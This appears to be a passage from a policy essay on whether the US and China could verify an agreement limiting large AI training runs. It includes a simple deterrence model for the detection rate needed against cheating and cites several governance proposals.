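Some critics doubt that the two governments would ever use the technology, even if it worked. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He notes that the United States is ahead in AI, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", though he also told Fox News that he and Xi both want AI rules for safety.

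The strongest reason for doubt may be the value of winning. Suppose a secret run is worth $L$ to a cheat if it succeeds, and detection in time would stop the run and cost the cheat a penalty $P$. If the probability of detection is $d$, cheating doesn't pay when

$$d>\frac{L}{L+P}$$

If the prize and the penalty are equal, a detection rate above 50 per cent is enough to deter cheating. The rate must exceed 90 per cent if the prize is worth nine times the penalty, and 99 per cent if it is worth 99 times the penalty. If detection comes only after the cheat has secured the model, the cheat keeps the prize even when caught, so no detection rate will deter it unless the penalty is larger than the prize.

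A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance might reject any agreement that slowed it down, or sign one and cheat. Daley accepts this objection and writes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. *How to Catch a GPU* also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before technical limits do.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Even if they are right, each government needs to know that the other is holding back too. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development because China might not do the same. Verification could address that concern, but only for a government willing to pause if China did.

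Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research until development can continue safely. They make verification a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust each other. The leading country would have to give up much of its advantage under such an agreement. It would give up less under Daley's agreement to declare large runs, but would still lose the benefit of surprise. Daley therefore expects that agreement to appeal to both countries only if neither believes a small lead would last.
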